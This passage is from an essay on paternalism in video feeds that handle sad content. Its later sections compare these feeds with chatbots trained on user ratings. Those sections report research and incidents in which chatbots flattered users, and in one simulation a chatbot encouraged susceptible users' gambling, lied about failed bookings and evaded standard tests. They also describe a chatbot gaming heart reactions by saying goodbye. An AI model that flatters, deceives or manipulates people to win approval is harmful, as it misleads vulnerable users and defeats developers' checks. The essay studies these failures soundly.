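TikTok's engineers proposed penalising repeated themes because bored users close the app. Under the third condition, a company that spaces out sad videos for that reason is not being paternalistic, even if its feed is identical to that of a company acting out of concern for its users. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, points out that a company could then avoid paternalism simply by not caring about its users. Donohue thinks we should ask whose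 decision it is. A mother can insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but the colour is normally up to him, even if she thinks a particular colour would do him good.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, distinguished hard paternalism from soft. Hard paternalism protects competent adults from the results of their fully voluntary choices, while soft paternalism protects people only from choices that are not voluntary enough. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that coercion, a factual mistake, bad reasoning, lack of thought or an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking can make a choice insufficiently voluntary. Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse.

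John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge shows the difference between soft and hard paternalism. If a man is about to cross and nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might not.

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, which is far more coercive than moving a video down a feed. *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, a 2018 handbook chapter, also criticises his account, though it treats the distinction as crucial to most arguments against paternalism. The distinction is useful here because lingering on a video often involves very little choice.

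### Whether a lower rank restricts anyone

Suppose a platform moves a video about loneliness from third place to thirtieth in the feed of someone who never asked for it. She can still search for the video, and she had no claim to see it third. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a father leaves money to one child to spend in the interests of another who is bad with money. The second child had no legal right to the inheritance, so it is hard to say the father interfered with that child's liberty. By the same reasoning, moving the video down does not normally meet Dworkin's first condition.

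Donohue reaches this conclusion about Click-Gap, a change Facebook made in 2019. It ranked posts lower if they linked to websites that got many clicks from Facebook but few from elsewhere, as fake news sites often do. Other philosophers had called the change justified paternalism, but their definition of paternalism does not require interference.

A platform does interfere if it gives a lower rank to content the user has asked for, such as when it hides posts about depression by someone she follows or pushes sad videos far down in her search results. Secrecy can also matter, because Dworkin counts it as interference to withhold information that a person has a right to.

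A user can lose something even when she remains free to watch what she chooses. A teenager who feels numb after a death, and assumes that nobody else ever has, would not think to search for videos about it, so she would not see them if her feed stopped showing them.

### The argument for a milder feed

The argument for lowering sad videos in a distressed user's feed has four premises:

1. Her lingering does not express a reflective preference for more of them.
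2. Seeing many more could harm her.
3. The platform already chooses the order.
4. A milder order is easy to escape.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that stopping on a video for a few seconds barely counts as a decision. But some lingering is deliberate. In *I See Me Here* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2023), a TikTok user describes watching videos about ADHD and autism more than once, usually without liking them, because "I really want to understand this". This user's replays were a better guide to what they wanted than the absence of likes.

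The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Lingering on sad videos is poor evidence that someone wants more of them, but it isn't evidence that she wants fewer. This is enough to justify ignoring the extra watch time, but not to justify ranking sad videos lower than they would have ranked without it.

**The risk of harm.** Experiments show that negative material can lower mood for a short time, but there is much less evidence about the effects of seeing a lot of it. Critics can fairly object that this is too little to justify changing anyone's feed, especially as the same videos comfort some people. Feinberg's sliding standard partly answers this objection, because it requires clearer evidence that a choice is voluntary when the possible harm is graver or harder to reverse. Eating disorders can be both, so a platform should have a clear sign that someone really wants a run of extreme-diet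 videos before showing them. It can accept a much weaker sign for break-up songs.

A milder feed could also have unintended effects, as the sleep reminders did. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the users in that experiment ended up better or worse off. A platform that changes feeds for users' benefit should therefore measure how they feel, and drop the change if it doesn't help.

Donohue argues that no ordering of a feed is a neutral baseline to which users are entitled. Critics can reply that ranking by watch time at least responds to what the user does, while showing her less sad content reflects a company's opinion of what is good for her. Donohue doubts that a profit-making business should ever act as if it were her parent or doctor.

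Still, using watch time is also a company's decision, made largely for business reasons. A company has to choose some order, but that doesn't entitle it to choose alone. Donohue thinks users and society should have a say because the largest platforms have so much influence, people depend on them, and users helped to build them. This premise therefore supports a milder feed only if users get some control over it.

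**Escaping the milder order.** Many of the people whom Milton and colleagues interviewed did not know about TikTok's "Not interested" button or had forgotten it, and several thought it did not work. One participant found that searching for "recovery" could lead to videos about addiction, and worried that searching for PTSD would bring up mostly veterans' experiences. People who can't steer out of a sad feed may not be able to steer out of a milder one either. The fourth premise is true only if the platform provides a switch that is easy to find and works.

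A platform can justify ignoring the extra seconds users spend on sad videos by showing that those seconds are poor evidence of preference and that it has to rank videos in some order anyway. To rank sad videos even lower, it also needs evidence of harm and an easy way for users to reverse the change.

### What some users would lose

Milton and colleagues interviewed 16 TikTok users aged 17 to 53 in 2022. Participants said videos about mental health made them feel "seen" and less alone. One used the videos to find words for feelings, which they then raised in therapy, and showed some to a psychiatrist, who arranged tests that led to an ADHD diagnosis. Another learned practical tips for living with sensory difficulties.

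The researchers recruited people who already engaged with such videos, so the interviews can't show how common these benefits are or whether the videos improved anyone's health. They do show what a crude limit on sad videos could remove. One participant chose a video in which the creator sits crying at a desk, with captions about feeling rejected when plans are cancelled, even while knowing it isn't a rejection. Software would very likely label this video sad, but many participants said such videos helped them process their own experiences.

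Most participants rarely posted, and they received this support without asking a stranger for help. A feed can provide it to someone who would never join a support group. Another participant said she watched mental health videos to process her feelings, and puppies and kittens to feel better. If a feed replaced all the mental health videos with puppies and kittens, she might feel better that evening but no longer see anyone who understood the problem.

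Critics can also object that a milder feed treats sadness as an illness. Grief and loneliness are often reasonable responses to what has happened to someone, and a platform that tries to cheer people up whenever they seem sad implies that something is wrong with them. Limiting repetition for everyone largely avoids this objection.

The people who make sad videos would lose out too. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts more people than it protects, as when a government stops companies from making cigarettes to protect smokers. Unlike a cigarette company, a person who posts about her own depression may need protection as much as her viewers do. If her audience suddenly disappears and nobody tells her why, she may conclude that people don't care. She has no right to a place in strangers' feeds, but the platform can do her less harm by limiting how many such videos each viewer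 receives than by ranking her video lower for everyone.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. As the economist Robert Sugden notes, their book *Nudge* says nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". For a feed, this would mean asking whether the user herself thinks the milder version is better.

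Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says that the "as judged by themselves" test works well when people have clear preferences beforehand or struggle with self-control. A viewer may want advice about seeing a doctor but keep getting melancholy clips, or she may repeatedly try and fail to stop watching those clips. In both cases, her own aim is a standard for judging the feed. But sometimes people would be content with either option, or their opinion depends on which one they get. Sunstein accepts that the test then has no single answer without further work.

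Low mood can easily lead users to approve of whichever feed they get. Suppose a woman feels low on Monday night and her feed is full of videos about loss. She might say she wants to keep it that way because it makes her feel understood. If the platform had given her a milder feed, she might have felt better by Tuesday and been glad of the change.

Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their test, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. A platform could similarly rely on Monday night's opinion when it wants longer sessions and on Tuesday's when it wants credit for improving wellbeing.

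On Feinberg's view, a user's gratitude on Tuesday would not justify overriding her choice on Monday. Arneson explains that what matters to Feinberg is how voluntary a choice is when a person makes it, so later approval doesn't turn hard paternalism into soft. The platform would have to show that Monday's choice wasn't voluntary enough. It could ask her what she wants on several days and in different moods, and act if her answers agreed. If they didn't, it would have no neutral way to pick between them, and the best solution would be to let her decide in advance which answer should count.

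### Four viewers

If a 14-year-old girl lingers on body-image videos, a platform may space out the weight-loss videos in her feed without asking her, as YouTube already does for some body-image themes. She has probably never decided that she wants a long run of them, and the possible harm is serious. Mill thought that the burden of proof falls on those who object to protecting a child, whereas for an adult of sound mind it falls on those who want to interfere. But Donohue's point about the colour of the coat applies here too. Her taste in dance, fashion and sport is her own, so the limit should not remove every video that shows a body. The platform should also tell her what it is limiting.

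A bereaved man may cry for an hour while watching widowers talk about their wives and know exactly what he is doing. If strong emotion alone made a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit interfering with any mourner's choices, and Feinberg's distinction would protect hardly anyone who was upset. The platform should not rank these videos lower. It can stop treating every replay as a request for more and, after a while, ask whether he wants more of them, fewer or about the same. These principles don't establish whether grief videos help people mourn, but he is better placed than the platform to notice whether they are helping him.

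One participant in Milton and colleagues' study, who was in recovery, looked for videos by trauma survivors after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion. The videos helped at first, but after they stopped helping, the feed kept showing trauma videos, many of them unrelated to the participant's own experience. The participant tried to bring back older interests by liking other videos, and reported sometimes feeling low for longer when the feed did not change.

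A user's request about sad content can be sincere but temporary, so a platform could let it expire after a week unless the user renews it. Recovery from an eating disorder is harder to handle, because recovery posts can reinforce the illness. If a user says she is recovering, the platform could limit dieting videos by default without changing what she sees from accounts she follows.

If an adult has made a considered request for sad content, overriding it would be hard paternalism and would clearly interfere with her choice. The platform can instead do what the soft paternalist does at the bridge. After she has watched a hundred sad videos in one evening, it can ask whether she still wants them, and then respect her answer.

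Arneson would allow more than this, because he thinks hard paternalism can be right when a person has an enormous amount to lose and the interference is slight. That might justify ranking the most despairing videos lower for someone who seems suicidal, but not for someone who enjoys melancholy music. Distress detectors raise so many false alarms that a platform often couldn't tell which of the two a user was.

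### Hidden changes, defaults, questions and advance choices

A platform could introduce a milder feed in several ways:

| Method | Does she know about it? | Does it work if she does nothing? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden adjustment | No | Yes | She can't object to it or reverse it |
| Disclosed default | Yes | Yes | She keeps it out of inertia |
| Direct question | Yes | No | Her mood at the time decides the answer |
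| Setting chosen in advance | Yes | Yes, once she has chosen it | When calm, she misjudges what will help |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when researchers told people about it and explained why they had chosen it. This weakens the main argument for hiding a change to users' feeds, which is that people might resist it if they knew. Feeds may be different, but a company that wants to keep its default secret should at least have to show that secrecy makes it work better. Dworkin also suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject its influence if she knew about it.

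TikTok has said publicly that it spaces out sad videos, but that is not enough, because a user who never reads company announcements won't know when this affects her. The app could show a short notice in her feed explaining that it is spacing out videos about loss because she has watched several to the end, with a button to turn this off.

The reason matters because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they are shown. Brown thinks this can be valuable, and describes a journalist who realised she was bisexual partly because of what Netflix and Spotify recommended. But people can also get the explanation wrong. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman thinks she must behave like a conservative one because her feed is full of conservative videos, when she is actually shown them because of where she lives. Someone whose feed fills with videos about depression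 might similarly decide she is depressed. A notice that mentions three videos she watched is less likely to mislead her than one that says she seems sad, and it doesn't require the platform to guess her mood.

Brown argues that a recommender system can hardly serve people's considered desires without asking what they are. The obvious way to ask is with a direct question, which is the best method for the bereaved man. It works less well in the middle of a bad night, when someone may press whatever button dismisses the question. Too many questions would also annoy users.

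A setting that the user chooses in advance avoids much of this. On Feinberg's view, a person's earlier voluntary choice can limit what she can do later, so a platform that applies the limit is carrying out her decision instead of replacing it. She could even choose to delay any loosening of the limit until the next morning.

Many people seem to want this kind of restraint. Brown cites an experiment that let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no incentive to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Because the experiment tested limits on phone time, it doesn't show that people would also choose to limit sad videos.

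A calm person can also be wrong about what she will need. She may be embarrassed by what she watches when she is low, or forget how much it helped to hear from someone in the same position. Someone who has been depressed for months may have no recent calm period in which to choose. So the setting should reduce sad videos rather than remove them, and it should expire unless the user renews it.

Few people look for settings, so the platform would have to show them this one. *Recommendation and Temptation* suggests letting users choose at the start between an engagement-based feed and one that gives more weight to what enriches them. New users don't yet know how either feed will affect them, so a platform that adopted this idea should ask again a few weeks later, preferably at the start of a daytime session and not after an hour of sad videos.

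## What chatbots trained on user approval have in common with these feeds

A feed that asked people what they wanted would depend less on watch time. Chatbot developers already ask in a limited way, by letting users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings become an approval signal when developers train the chatbot on them. Users give ratings deliberately, which avoids the most obvious weakness of watch time. But users also approve of replies that flatter or mislead them, so a chatbot trained to win approval can serve some of them badly.

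### How ratings enter training

At the core of a chatbot is a language model, which first learns to produce text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to give better answers, often in four steps:

1. Users or paid raters judge replies, for example by choosing the better of two.
2. Engineers train a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements.
3. The chatbot writes replies to many prompts, and the reward model scores them.
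4. Engineers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

When raters choose between two replies, a common type of reward model gives each reply a score such that:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters prefer an agreeable reply to a frank one 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the scores differ by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. Training can turn this slight preference into a much stronger habit. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the chatbot for moving too far from how it wrote before. If the strength of the penalty is β, the ideal result of training multiplies the original odds of the agreeable reply by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. With two replies that were equally likely at the start:

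| Penalty (β) | Odds of the agreeable reply | How often the chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | About 58 to 1 | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but the formula is standard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Most people use the word more broadly, to mean telling users what they want to hear.

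### Where feeds and chatbots differ

| Step | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Seconds watched, including replays | A thumbs-up, a heart or another message |
| Inference | A model predicts how long this user will watch | A reward model predicts which replies people will approve of |
| Optimisation | The system ranks existing videos by their scores | Training makes high-scoring replies more likely |
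| Possible effect on the user | Lower mood, and longer viewing of sad videos | Misplaced confidence, and more trust in the chatbot |

Someone who replays a video about grief may not like it at all, so a platform that relies on watch time can be wrong about what users like. A user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up probably does like it, but the developer can still be wrong about whether the reply did her any good.

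A feed is also limited to videos that somebody has made, and a platform can learn from earlier viewers' reactions before recommending one widely. A chatbot writes its reply for one person, using what she has just told it. It can agree with a suspicion about her sister that no video has mentioned, in a reply that nobody else will see.

The timing also differs. A feed can respond to one person's viewing within minutes, whereas a thumbs-up normally affects a chatbot later, when the developer trains a new version for everybody. One user's ratings therefore have little effect on the chatbot she uses. But training on millions of ratings can teach a chatbot which kinds of people like which kinds of reply, and it can apply this as soon as she describes herself.

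### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that users complained the model had become obsequious.

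The update combined several changes, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This explanation doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, because the changes arrived together. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

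Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on stored prompts, and the results looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training on ratings had led the model to please people, this trial was bound to favour the update, because it also measured whether people were pleased.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions. By Sunday, April 27, it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

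OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### A simulation with a few susceptible users

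Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on user approval might do in the worst case (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Carroll and co-author Anca Dragan had earlier simulated recommender systems that change users' preferences. The 2024 study used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training.

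Other language models simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version. The conversations covered four situations: people seeking help with problems such as gambling or drinking, people deciding whether to try something risky, political questions, and bookings that failed because of a technical error.

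The researchers set up the ratings so that, at first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Perhaps unsurprisingly, within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging gamblers to gamble and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

In one test, only some of the people seeking help rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Many of the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left those descriptions out.

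The chatbot learned to treat vulnerable people differently because doing so earned better ratings, though nobody had told it to look for them. A feed can similarly sort users by mood without anyone labelling them. The chatbot's behaviour was also hard to detect with standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The version trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

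The researchers then tried two remedies. Adding safety examples improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler behaviour. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking.

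This is early work with small models and no real users, and the share of real people who would reward such replies is unknown. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of Llama-3-8B. Today's models are far more capable and have had much more safety training. The simulation is good evidence that training on approval can produce behaviour aimed at a small group, but not of how often this happens in products.

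### Trials with real users

Meta has since trained chatbots on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart. Only about one message in 1,000 got one. They trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction, and gave each at least a million live prompts:

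| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. It also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. When a user said their day was going badly, the reward model scored a reply with encouragement and a list of resources higher than one that asked what was wrong. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where lonely or distressed users are probably more common. Han and colleagues didn't report how any of these users felt later.

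A feed that optimises watch time is designed to keep people watching, whereas this chatbot sometimes ended conversations too soon. Both systems repeated whatever usually accompanied the signal they were optimised for.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Meta team optimised the characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement, a goal much closer to a feed's. Engagement here meant how regularly and how much people used the characters. In week-long trials, seven of eight new versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much.

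Nie and colleagues also predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, which they treated as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content". This signal has the same weakness as watch time. A person who can't stop going over a break-up will keep typing, whether or not the conversation is helping. The team decided against training directly on this signal or on thumbs-ups, partly because it found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. It used both signals only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on paid raters, who picked the more engaging of two replies.

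Even so, people used one version 2.9% less, although the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. The team took this as a warning that it had optimized too hard for the reward model's scores, a case of Goodhart's law. It could detect the problem because engagement fell. If engagement had risen while users felt worse, the version would have counted as a success, because the paper reports no measure of wellbeing.

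### What people approve of

In March 2026 Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a study in *Science* that compared 11 AI models with human advisers. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that the human advisers told advice seekers they were in the right 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. Lee notes that the figures fit together only as percentage points, though some reports say 49% more often. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of about 2,000 stories from an online forum where most readers had blamed the writer.

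The team also ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering model, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. A developer who looked only at trust and repeat use would have chosen the flattering model.

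Users may not notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 beginners worked on problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Only seven noticed a difference and could describe it in terms related to sycophancy, and participants rated both chatbots highly.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Software flagged conversations that could lead users to a false view of reality, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of bereavement, abuse or suicidal thoughts.

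In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The comparison can't show that the risky replies caused the high ratings, because people rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. But it suggests that whether ratings reflect a harm can depend on whether the user recognises it.

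Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. These users are an extreme case, so the analysis can't show how common the problem is among users in general.

### What developers report in late 2026

The developers say different things about their goals. In its two accounts from 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it trains on user ratings, and Meta has described optimising its social characters for engagement. Anthropic collects ratings, but Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked there, don't say that it trains Claude on thumbs-ups. They write that human feedback still plays a central role in training chatbots generally.

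They did test one of the company's reward models, which it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen replies were neither much better nor much worse than those picked without it. A reward model like this doesn't seem to increase harmful agreement, as raw ratings might, but it doesn't reduce it either.

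Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, cover sycophancy or users' wellbeing. Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Either problem could hurt a distressed user. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included user wellbeing, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that included wellbeing.

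In a post about protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it also tests how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. Tests like these evaluate what a model writes, so they can detect a clearly dangerous or flattering reply, but not whether someone who talked to the chatbot every night for a month was better or worse off for it.

### Lessons for both kinds of system

Checking subgroups as well as averages is at least as important for chatbots as for feeds. Suppose a developer tests an update on 30,000 conversations, of which 100 involve severely vulnerable users, the rate that Sharma and colleagues found. If the update raises the share of harmful replies in those 100 from 5% to 15%, the whole test will contain ten more harmful replies, an increase of 0.03 percentage points that nobody would notice. A separate test on 1,000 conversations with such users would show harmful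 replies rising from about 50 to about 150.

A chatbot developer can find distressed users more easily than a video platform can, because people often tell a chatbot what is wrong, while a feed records only that they kept watching. Judging the results is harder for the developer, who has to decide whether each reply was good for the person who received it, while a platform can count sad videos.

A chatbot developer who rewards another message or a longer session can make the same mistake as these video feeds, which is to treat a distressed user's continued use as approval. This is less of a problem with a thumbs-up, which does express approval, at least in the moment. Developers shouldn't reward short conversations instead, because someone in crisis may need to keep talking until she has found help. Meta's chatbot, trained to seek heart reactions, showed how easily a system can learn to say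 goodbye.

A video platform could measure its feed's effects after the session by asking users the next day how they feel. A chatbot developer should ask too, and would probably hear from people who regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote. But someone who came away believing something false may still be grateful a week later. Developers therefore also need checks that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether a claim was true or, as in the Stanford experiments, whether people became less willing to make up after a quarrel.

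Chatbot developers can do only part of their safeguard testing without exposing vulnerable users. They can try a new version on simulated users or stored conversations before anyone in distress uses it, and Williams and colleagues showed that such a test can reveal behaviour that standard tests miss. Feeds are harder to test this way because simulated users have no real moods for the videos to change. Simulated chatbot users are limited too, since they react only as their designers expect, so developers still need trials with people.

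OpenAI's plan for an opt-in test phase is fairer than TikTok's holdout experiment, which withheld a safeguard from users without their knowledge. But volunteers who enjoy trying new software may include few people in crisis, so a trial could go well because the people most at risk weren't in it. A developer could keep its existing protections on for everyone in the trial, have trained reviewers check conversations in which users mention serious distress, and decide beforehand how many harmful replies would end the trial. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o, so a developer could end a trial quickly if it reached that limit.
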